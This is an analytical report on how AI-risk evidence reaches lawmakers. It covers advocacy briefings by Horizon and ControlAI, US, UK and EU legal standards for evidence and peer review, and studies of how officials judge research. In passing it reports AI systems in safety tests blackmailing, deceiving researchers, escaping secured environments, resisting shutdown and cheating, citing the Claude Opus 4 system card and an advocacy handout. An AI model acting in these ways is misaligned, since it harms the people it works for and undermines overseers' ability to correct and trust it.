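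Horizon's backers don't look small by spending, though they do by headcount. The $11.8 million grant in 2023 was nearly three times what OpenAI would spend on lobbying in a year at its early-2026 rate. But Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, according to figures García Martínez quotes from another advocate, while Horizon made 15 congressional placements over several years. Only 18 of the lobbyists were OpenAI's, and many of the others presumably worked on matters other than AI.

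Neither comparison is quite fair. Horizon's spending also covers fellows in federal agencies and think tanks, and lobbying totals exclude election spending, which reached tens of millions of dollars in the midterms, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026). The comparisons also don't account for access, since a fellow may see a draft bill every day while a lobbyist has to request a meeting.

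### Private papers and one-line findings

Some private briefings come with an unpublished document. In April 2023 RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at a network of policy groups. According to Politico, he wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final. The staffers therefore had a proposal from an expert at a respected institution, but it had not gone through the review RAND gives its reports or faced public criticism.

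Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is an unusually direct account of a reaction, but "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing at about the same time, but they may not have taken the idea from Alstott's plan, since Altman had also urged it in public.

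Volunteers now carry findings to Congress as well. Torres, an advocate, offers other volunteers a handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, to leave with congressional offices. It compresses years of research into one sentence stating that AI systems in safety tests have "escaped secured environments, deceived researchers, and crossed bioweapons-relevant thresholds". The sentence names no model, company or test, so an aide who wanted to check the test conditions would already have to know which tests to look for. Each claim has some basis, but "crossed" is stronger than Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it could no longer rule out meaningful help with bioweapons.

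Even simple facts change as people pass them on. Torres describes a companion cheat sheet as drawing on lessons from more than 140 "congressional briefings", but the 140 briefings García Martínez wrote about took place in Britain, with members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

Some safety groups also give lawmakers live demonstrations. These are good evidence that a system can do a particular task, but the presenter chooses the task, and an audience that watches one successful run can't tell how often the system fails. A staged version of the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test would therefore be much less informative than the system card, though more memorable.

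### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published unusually detailed figures on its briefings. García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians themselves. Two people from ControlAI usually attended. They asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement that reports experts' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national security and calls for Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation".

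García Martínez writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown. Such findings come largely from company tests and preprints. She also describes choosing the examples most likely to resonate with each listener. Good teachers do this too, but a listener who hears only the most striking results will probably overestimate how typical they are.

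*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. The post discloses that its authors belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. It reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5% among politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 must have come some other way, such as by email.

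The conversion rate probably reflects some real persuasion, because signing a public statement about extinction is politically risky. Staffers and MPs at first told ControlAI that nobody would do it. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who don't, and the campaign had no comparison group. García Martínez herself attributes some of the growing interest to deepfake scandals and the visible pace of AI. A signature also doesn't show which part of the statement persuaded the signer. An MP could sign mainly because the government had promised regulation and not delivered it.

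lgonza calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, but that depends on whom one counts. About half of the 93 signatories at Westminster were MPs, which works out at roughly three a month. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, more than seven a month. It had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a familiar cause, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a campaign that started without contacts.

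ControlAI has since used the same method in Canada. Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that one employee briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers, over 40 of whom publicly support a similar statement. Andrea (2026) credits ControlAI's work in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* with prompting hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where two of its staff testified.

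The clearest effect on a legislative text is in Britain. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, according to lgonza, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The House of Commons hadn't considered it by May. None of these accounts reports that a briefing changed a vote.

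In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, who can propose a law but seldom pass one without the government's support. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large employers and investors. The count also ends before Burnham took office, so it can't explain his government's answer.

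## Does any rule require governments to rely on peer-reviewed evidence?

No rule requires Congress, US state legislatures, or British or EU lawmakers to base laws on peer-reviewed research. Most existing requirements apply to agencies. Since 2005, US federal agencies have had to arrange expert review of the most important scientific information they publish. That rule covers the agency's own document, not each source it cites. It also has wide exemptions, and nobody can enforce it in court.

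### Most laws need no proof in court

When a company challenges an ordinary economic law under the US Constitution, courts usually apply rational-basis review, upholding the law if they can think of any plausible reason for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a law that required some small satellite-television systems to get a local franchise but exempted those serving buildings with a single owner. A lower court had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for facts to justify the distinction. The FCC replied that the only good reason it knew of was one a judge on that court had already suggested.

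The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway and offered its own reasons, such as that tenants with one landlord might have more bargaining power. It accepted that these assumptions could be wrong, but held that a legislature may act on reasonable speculation without any data. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but complained that the test was "tantamount to no review at all".

The unsourced finding in California's SB 1047 that AI might create "novel threats" would have more than met this standard. Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" was a political judgement, and no court would have imposed it on an ordinary safety rule. A state AI law can still fail for other reasons, such as a conflict with federal law, but those disputes seldom depend on whether a study was peer-reviewed.

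### Laws about speech need more

The First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as people's, and it limits the government's power to make them speak. Courts therefore ask for evidence when a law restricts or compels speech.

The leading example is a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would otherwise drop many of these stations, which would then decline or close. In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, back for more evidence that the danger was real. The parties spent another 18 months building a record of tens of thousands of pages. In 1997 the Court upheld the law, five to four. It held that Congress must draw "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", a standard it described as more lenient than the one for agencies.

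Much of that evidence resembled testimony about AI. It included studies, anecdotes, an internal company memo and statements by broadcasters who stood to gain from the law. The dissenters objected to the reliance on interested parties. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied for the majority that legislatures naturally hear from the people a law affects most, and that much of the testimony cited independent sources and facts that others could verify.

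A court following *Turner* could therefore accept a system card or an evaluator's report as part of the record. It would presumably give less weight to a claim with no traceable source, such as the "recent estimates" of computing power in Kokotajlo's Senate statement. The government could also add evidence gathered after the law passed, as it did in *Turner*. California, for example, might defend SB 53 by citing the incidents of 2026, although courts don't always defer to a state legislature as much as they do to Congress.

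Laws that target speech because of its content face a much harder test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California had cited psychological studies published in journals, but the Court found that they mostly showed correlation and did not prove that the games caused harm. It also denied the state the deference Congress had received in *Turner*.

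### The challenge to California's training-data law

Most AI laws passed so far require disclosure, so the rules on compelled speech matter a good deal. The main test case is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its free-speech rights and would expose trade secrets (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

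Judge Jesus Bernal chose a stricter test than the lenient one courts have for rules that make businesses disclose plain facts, such as warnings in advertisements. Under the stricter test, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In the order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Bernal reasoned that the Supreme Court has mostly reserved the lenient test for misleading advertising.

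In March 2026, Bernal still refused to block the law while the case continued. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but he did not have enough information to find that it was likely to win. The gaps in the evidence counted against xAI because a company seeking an early injunction has to show that it will probably succeed, but at trial California has to justify the law, so the gaps could count against the state.

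California told the Ninth Circuit that its AI training data transparency law (AB2013) serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, Law360 reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) called the law modest on its face but thought the suit worth following for its constitutional arguments.

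SB 53 could be harder to defend than AB 2013 because it makes developers describe catastrophic risks and their plans for managing them, and assessing risk involves more opinion than listing datasets. In 2024 the same appeals court applied the strictest First Amendment test and blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children.

A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure also blocked only some of the requirements. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The business groups that sued had based their case on the First Amendment, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District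 of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* shows. Opponents of SB 53 could cite both rulings. California could reply that large AI developers already publish much of this material voluntarily, which makes the burden lighter.

### What agencies have to show

Agencies have less freedom than legislatures. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency has to consider the relevant evidence, respond to significant comments and explain how its conclusion follows from the evidence.

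A US agency does not need excellent data to justify a decision. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's decision to relax limits on media ownership, even though the agency had only fragmentary data on the effect on stations owned by women and minorities. The law firm Severson & Werson notes that the FCC had asked the public for better data and received none, and that it had no duty to conduct its own study. An agency could therefore rely on an AI preprint if it was the best evidence available. But if a commenter pointed out that the preprint had no control group, the agency would have to address the objection.

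Agencies take a greater legal risk when they rely on redacted evidence. In 2008 a federal appeals court found that the FCC had broken the law by basing a rule about broadband over power lines on its own staff studies while withholding parts of them, which kept the public from commenting properly. An agency that based an AI rule on a redacted company report might face the same objection, though a court could treat a company's trade secrets differently from an agency's own studies.

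Some of the most drastic decisions are largely exempt from this review. Export-control law exempts most actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. The exemption probably covered the Commerce Department's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. If so, the department could restrict a product within days on evidence that would have taken months to defend in an ordinary rule.

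A legislature can require scientific review by statute. California's environmental agencies, for example, must send the scientific basis of a rule to outside reviewers before adopting it. SB 53 does not require outside scientific review in the yearly review of its definitions.

### The peer-review bulletin

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a short section of a large spending bill, without holding hearings on it. The act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to write guidelines on the quality of the information agencies publish. It also lets people affected by that information ask for corrections.

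Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist and former OMB official who had worked for the tobacco company Philip Morris, helped draft the act, and critics have long regarded it as a tool for industries that want to slow regulation. Supporters say it only asks agencies to be accurate. Groups outside industry have used it too. In 2004 a group representing government scientists used it to challenge federal data on the endangered Florida panther, and the Fish and Wildlife Service later conceded errors. But the act gives challengers little power if an agency refuses to correct itself. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the salt industry over government statements about sodium, and held that the act creates no enforceable right to accurate information.

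OMB used the act as its main authority for a peer-review rule, which it issued in December 2004. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) has two tiers:

- *Influential scientific information* is information that will have "a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions". An agency must have experts review it before publication, but can choose how. A few letters from specialists may be enough.
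- *Highly influential scientific assessments* are reviews of a body of knowledge that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. The agency generally can't use its own scientists as reviewers. It has to give the reviewers enough information to understand the data and methods, and publish both their report and its response.

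Journal publication doesn't automatically satisfy the bulletin. OMB noted that the intensity of review varies greatly between journals, and that a journal's referees may not have asked the questions that matter for policy. It also ruled out public comment as a substitute for peer review, because commenters may not be qualified or impartial. For highly influential assessments, OMB wanted stricter review than some journals provide, because referees often can't see the underlying data.

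The bulletin doesn't directly cover a company's own study. But if an agency adopts the study's findings as its official view, the bulletin applies as it would to the agency's own work. An agency that only links to a system card has no duty to review it.

The exemptions relevant to AI include those for urgent health and safety findings, and for national security or foreign affairs information when review would interfere with secrecy or speed. Decisions on individual licences are mostly exempt too, so a future regulator that approved or blocked one model at a time might not have to arrange peer review. An agency head can also waive the requirements for a compelling reason.

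Scientists strongly opposed the first draft. Public Citizen's *OMB’s Second Draft of Peer Review Bulletin Creates New Problems* (2004) credited them with forcing OMB to drop its plans for open political control over the release of health and safety information, but warned that the revised draft left other openings for political and industry influence. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that OMB kept significant power to decide what counts as "highly influential". Other commenters thought OMB had weakened the bulletin too much. Political delay was a real danger, but the final version left most choices to the agencies, which also makes it easy for them to do very little.

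### "Gold Standard Science"

In May 2025 President Trump added more requirements with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order lists nine qualities that agencies' science should have, including being reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and "subject to unbiased peer review". Tran and colleagues point out that the Biden administration had also told agencies to follow the best available science, in a 2021 memorandum that Trump withdrew.

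The order does not forbid agencies from using preprints. It directs officials to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Peer review is one of several factors, along with study design, replicability and the reliability of the data, so a well-designed preprint with public data could outweigh a weak journal article.

The demands for openness may have more effect on AI policy. Agencies must, where practicable, publish the data and models behind influential information, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information. CAISI's PortBench test is private, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Officials should also avoid "overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires them or they are "otherwise pertinent". An opponent of AI regulation could cite this rule against work on human extinction, though the second exception is broad.

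The White House science office issued guidance on the nine qualities in June 2025 and left agencies to adapt their own policies. The University of Houston's *Gold Standard Science* page lists the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, among the agencies with an implementation document. NIST already had information-quality standards and an Editorial Review Board. Review by NIST staff might satisfy the bulletin's lower tier but would not meet the higher one, which generally bars an agency's own scientists from serving as reviewers.

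Defenders see the order as overdue. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. Lewis said the order confronted the problem that many published results don't hold up when others repeat the work. The order also tells agencies to protect staff who disagree with accepted scientific views.

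FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) to the order's claim that public confidence in scientists had collapsed, because surveys showed that confidence had begun to recover. IFLScience objected that, under the order, an appointee will decide when an agency must correct its findings, using a "nebulous" definition of good science.

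The second criticism is more serious. The order puts a senior appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. The appointee "may consult" officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process, but isn't required to have that expertise or to seek it in each case. The order also creates no right to sue. It had been in force for a year when HHS issued its false citations, which an outside lawyer found.

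### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four kinds of document or event that appeared in earlier sections.

| Case | Is peer review required? | Settled | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findings in a state bill, such as SB 53 | No | The federal peer-review rules don't bind states, and ordinary economic laws need only a plausible reason | How much evidence a court would want for SB 53's disclosure duties |
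| A Senate hearing, such as the one on AI agents in September 2026 | No | The bulletin and the executive order cover executive agencies, not Congress | The hearing record could help to defend a later law that affects speech |
| NIST's voluntary guide to generative AI, July 2024 | Probably, for NIST's own scientific statements | The bulletin covers NIST and isn't limited to binding rules | That the guide counts as influential |
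| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025 | Probably, unless an exemption applies | CAISI is part of NIST, and the bulletin exempts some national security information | That the evaluation counts as influential and isn't exempt |

NIST could argue that its guide mostly recommends actions and contains little scientific information of its own. But the guide also describes what generative AI can do and how it causes harm, and many companies use NIST's advice to decide how to manage risk. OMB's definition includes effects on private decisions, so the guide isn't exempt just because it's voluntary. If the bulletin applies, NIST would need experts to review the guide's statements, but it could still cite the 22 or so arXiv papers with no known peer-reviewed version.

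The DeepSeek evaluation fits the definition better, because it was meant to inform decisions about using Chinese models. It was also controversial and fairly novel, which could put it in the higher tier if it counts as an assessment of a body of knowledge rather than a set of new test results. CAISI could invoke the national security exemption, but only if review would have interfered with secrecy or speed. CAISI could make that case more easily for the one-week assessment of Kimi K3. The executive order gives agencies even more discretion, because the agency head alone decides whether it applies to national security work.

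The bulletin also excludes press releases. Secretary Lutnick's warning about foreign AI therefore needed no expert review, even if the evaluation itself did.

### Britain and the European Union

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament because its evidence was poor. They can overturn a minister's decision if it was irrational, but that test is hard to meet and includes no special rule for unreviewed research. Government guidance encourages departments to take outside expert advice and check its quality. Under the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, ministers should respect advisers' independence and explain publicly when they reject advice. None of this would stop a minister from using an AISI report that no journal had reviewed.

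EU courts look more closely at the science behind precautionary measures. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, even though the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to people. The judges accepted that lawmakers could act before the science was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Lawmakers could also reject the committee's opinion if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. An AI measure based on good preprints could meet this test.

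The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models. Members must have current expertise and be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. The Act doesn't require the panel to cite peer-reviewed papers, so the panel could base an alert on a developer's incident report or on a preprint posted that week.

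## Why do reputation and speed count for more than peer review?

The law mostly leaves officials free to choose their evidence. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how officials judge it, mainly in health, education and environmental policy. They have found that officials care whether a study is sound. But officials also need the study before they have to decide, and few can check its methods themselves, so they look at who produced it.

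### Truth, usefulness and fairness

Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas asked 155 decision-makers in American mental health agencies to rate real research reports. In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), they concluded that officials apply two tests to research. In the truth test, officials decide whether they can rely on the research by considering the quality of the work and whether the result fits what they already believe. In the utility test, they consider whether it helps them do their job, either by suggesting a practical step or by challenging current policy.

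The decision-makers cared more about method when a finding surprised them, so a familiar result can partly make up for doubtful quality. An official who already fears AI may therefore accept a weak study that a sceptic would criticise. Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health*, compared 155 decision-makers with 100 social scientists. Both groups judged research in much the same way, although the social scientists had expected officials to use different standards.

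David Cash and colleagues drew on environmental and development programmes in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) to argue that research influences decisions when people see it as credible (scientifically adequate), salient (relevant to the decision at hand) and legitimate (produced fairly, with respect for opposing views and interests). Improving one of these often damages another. For example, journal review can make a paper more credible, but the paper loses its salience if it comes out after the decision has been made.

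The table applies both sets of terms to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported the blackmail test.

| Term | What the official wants to know | The Claude Opus 4 system card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research quality, or credibility | Did they do the work properly? | Anthropic described the prompt and the lack of other options, but judged its own results |
| Fit with expectations | Does it match what I know? | It does for a legislator who fears losing control of AI, but not for a sceptic such as David Sacks |
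| Guidance for action | Does it tell me what to do? | Not much, since the card proposes no law |
| Challenge to current policy | Is what we do now wrong? | Perhaps, because no federal law required Anthropic to publish the result |
| Salience | Does it bear on my decision now? | Yes, since California was considering SB 53 and Congress a freeze on state AI laws |
| Legitimacy | Was the process fair to all sides? | Anthropic printed Apollo's advice against releasing an early version, but it also chose most of the tests |

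Peer review bears mainly on the first row. When Sacks and Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt its competitors, they were mostly attacking the company's legitimacy, so a journal's approval of the method would hardly have satisfied them.

### What officials say they trust

For their study of how the two US parties cite research, Furnas and colleagues also surveyed congressional staff, lobbyists, judges, state officials and others who work in or around politics (nearly 3,500 people, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*). About 44% of the Democrats completely trusted scientists to produce accurate and unbiased knowledge, compared with 10% of the Republicans. When partial trust is included, the figures were 96% and 64%. The partisan gap was wider than in a separate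 survey of 1,000 likely voters.

The survey also asked about the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Among Democrats, 61% called them "very trustworthy", compared with 23% of Republicans, though some of the other Republicans may have trusted them moderately. The Academies send their reports to outside reviewers before release, so a lack of review can't explain the difference. Peer review probably won't change the mind of a legislator who expects AI scientists to be biased.

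The survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials that Topazian and colleagues published in 2024 fits Weiss and Bucuvalas's account. The officials valued data, which help a public comment pass the truth test, and technical recommendations, which help it pass the utility test. They were recalling their own work, though, and may have overstated how much attention they paid to data.

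Interviews in California give a less flattering picture. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policymaking, reports that political calculation often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues. One interviewee recalled that after budget cuts had closed the Assembly's research office, the subject experts "were the lobbyists now". Another described going to "our usual suspects" for information. The interviews were about health, but the same legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53, and an aide analysing an AI bill has the same reasons to call someone familiar. Fellows and company lobbyists deliberately make themselves familiar to aides.

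Even agencies that depend on published science don't treat peer review as proof that a study is usable. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology*, a 2026 review, found that the systematic reviews policymakers use often keep only about 5% of the papers they first find. The rest fail criteria that academics often don't know about. Some of those papers are presumably off topic, but many had probably passed peer review and still lacked something the agency needed.

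### What experiments have found

Surveys record what officials say about themselves. A few researchers have instead varied the evidence and watched how officials responded.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues report two experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs in response. They valued studies with larger samples more, but on average didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Research can clearly change policy, at least when the policy is cheap and few people oppose it, but a frontier AI bill is a much harder case.

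In *Weighing the Evidence*, Eva Vivalt, Aidan Coville and Sampada KC used workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test how policymakers choose between studies. Policymakers cared more about whether a result would apply in their own country than about the rigour of the study, while researchers had the opposite priorities. If a local expert recommended a programme, policymakers would accept an increase in school enrolment that was 6.3 percentage points smaller. Most real programmes have a smaller total effect than that.

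In a related paper, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how uncertain an estimate was. Officials who read METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may make the same mistake, even if the range of 5.3 to 66 hours appears beside it.

Nozomi Nakajima studied about 2,000 American education officials in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (2021). The officials preferred studies that were large, covered several sites or looked at places like their own. These features mostly affect whether a result will carry over to another school district, and they mattered more to the officials than the research design.

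None of these experiments varied whether a study had passed peer review, and none was about AI. Two others come closer to testing peer review, but with different participants. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes a trial by Christakis and colleagues (2000), in which 264 American physicians rated articles and abstracts. The researchers varied whether they named the source, which was either the famous *New England Journal of Medicine* or the much less prestigious *Southern Medical Journal*. Naming the journal made little difference to the ratings. Both journals use peer review, so the trial tested the effect of prestige, and it did so among readers who could judge the methods for themselves, as officials reading about AI often can't.

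In *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), Tobias Wingen and colleagues tested the preprint label on members of the public in Germany and the United States. Without an explanation, people found psychology results just as credible in a preprint as in a peer-reviewed article. After reading a short explanation of peer review, they trusted the preprints less. Officials may therefore disregard peer review partly because nobody has told them what "preprint" means. If so, a sentence explaining the term at the top of a committee analysis might change how legislators read it. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives legislative staff the same AI finding with and without a note that it had passed peer review.

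### Review, releases and sessions compared

Even an official who strongly preferred peer-reviewed research would often have to decide without it, because journal review can take six months to two years, as an earlier section reported. The table compares two AI papers with recent model releases and two California bills.

| What happened | Dates | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Betley and colleagues' misalignment paper, from preprint to *Nature* | February 2025 to January 2026 | 11 months |
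| DeepSeek's R1 model, from release to the paper in *Nature* | January to September 2025 | 8 months |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview to its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| That card to the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 9 June to 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
| SB 1047, from introduction to veto | 7 February to 29 September 2024 | Just under 8 months |
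| SB 53, from introduction to signature | 7 January to 29 September 2025 | Just under 9 months |

Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 card on 22 May 2025, and California committee staff were citing it by the middle of July. If the card's blackmail result had first gone through an eleven-month journal review, it would have appeared in April 2026, almost seven months after Newsom signed SB 53. Some legislatures have even less time, such as the one in Texas, which normally meets for 140 days every two years.

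But speed doesn't always justify citing unreviewed work. Conferences are quicker than journals, and a researcher who submits a paper to NeurIPS in May usually has an answer by late September. Each Congress lasts two years, and by September 2026 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on evaluating advanced AI had waited a year for a vote. A paper submitted on the day they introduced the bill could well have passed review by then. Delay is a much better excuse for citing an unreviewed test of last month's model than for citing an unreviewed paper about how models learn, because that paper will still matter next year.

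Publishing quickly also means correcting some errors after publication. Anthropic didn't correct the figures on cheating in the Opus 4 system card until September 2025. An aide who had relied on them in July would have had no reason to check them again.

### When reputation is a reasonable guide

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson should choose between experts. Someone who can't follow the technical argument can still look at how well each expert answers the other side, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert, whether the expert has an interest in the answer, and how often the expert has been right. Goldman added that agreement counts for little when the experts got their opinions from one another. Peer review is one way of learning what qualified people think.

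A minister has good reason to trust the AI Security Institute's hacking tests over a stranger's blog post. The institute has tested dozens of models, it doesn't sell any, and developers would complain if its scores were badly wrong.

Officials elsewhere use similar shortcuts. Health policymakers in Mali, interviewed for *Factors influencing the utilization of research findings by health policy-makers*, said they trusted research from the World Health Organization because of its source. One said that when a paper was in the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *Science*, "right away we jump on it". Peer review counts here, but through the journal's name. Another preferred research that the policymakers had commissioned themselves, because "what is in my hand, that, I can defend". Officials who expect hostile questions have good reason to want a source that other people already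 respect.

Prominent research also seems more likely to be cited by both parties, though Furnas points out in Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026) that the parties may cite the same paper for opposite reasons.

Reputation is a poor guide when someone is famous for something other than being right about the question. Running a successful AI company shows skill at raising money, hiring researchers and selling products. The job gives the chief executive valuable access to unreleased models, but also a stake in what people believe about those models.

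### Von der Leyen and human reasoning

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025) argued for a more flexible EU budget. As an example, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said, without giving a source, that the Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026.

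The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for one (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied after about three months that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

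On 10 November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later they had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Shrishak and Birhane, who had both worked on the campaign. In the letter's main paragraphs, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the signatories dismiss the evidence as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and mention Amodei, Huang and Altman but not Bengio.

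That omission is serious because Bengio is a university professor and Turing Award winner who has no AI product to sell and has warned about the technology's dangers for years. But his testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 doesn't support the claim. He said human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away, which allows for 2026 but doesn't make it the expected date.

The executives' best-known statements from before the speech don't support the date much better. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang said in March 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years, or by 2029. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build human-level AI, but he gave no year. The Commission may have had other remarks in mind. But if these were typical, von der Leyen took the earliest date any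 of the four had mentioned and presented it as what "we expect".

The Commission could have used better evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a January 2024 preprint by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On average, they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. The survey doesn't contradict von der Leyen, because "approaching human reasoning" is a much lower bar than outperforming people at every task. But it would have supported a more careful claim, that experts were quickly bringing their forecasts forward and disagreed widely about the date. That claim would also have been a better argument for a flexible budget.

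The Commission more or less retreated to this position. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. Some coverage had meanwhile overstated the claim. Von der Leyen had said "approach", which the scientists' letter quoted correctly, but MLex's summary and L'Indipendente's translation changed the word to "reach".

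The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, RTÉ reported. The link suggests that someone used a chatbot to look for sources, possibly after the ICCL had asked for them, though it doesn't show that the sources were false. If the search came after the request, the list of names may not show what the speechwriter had read in May.

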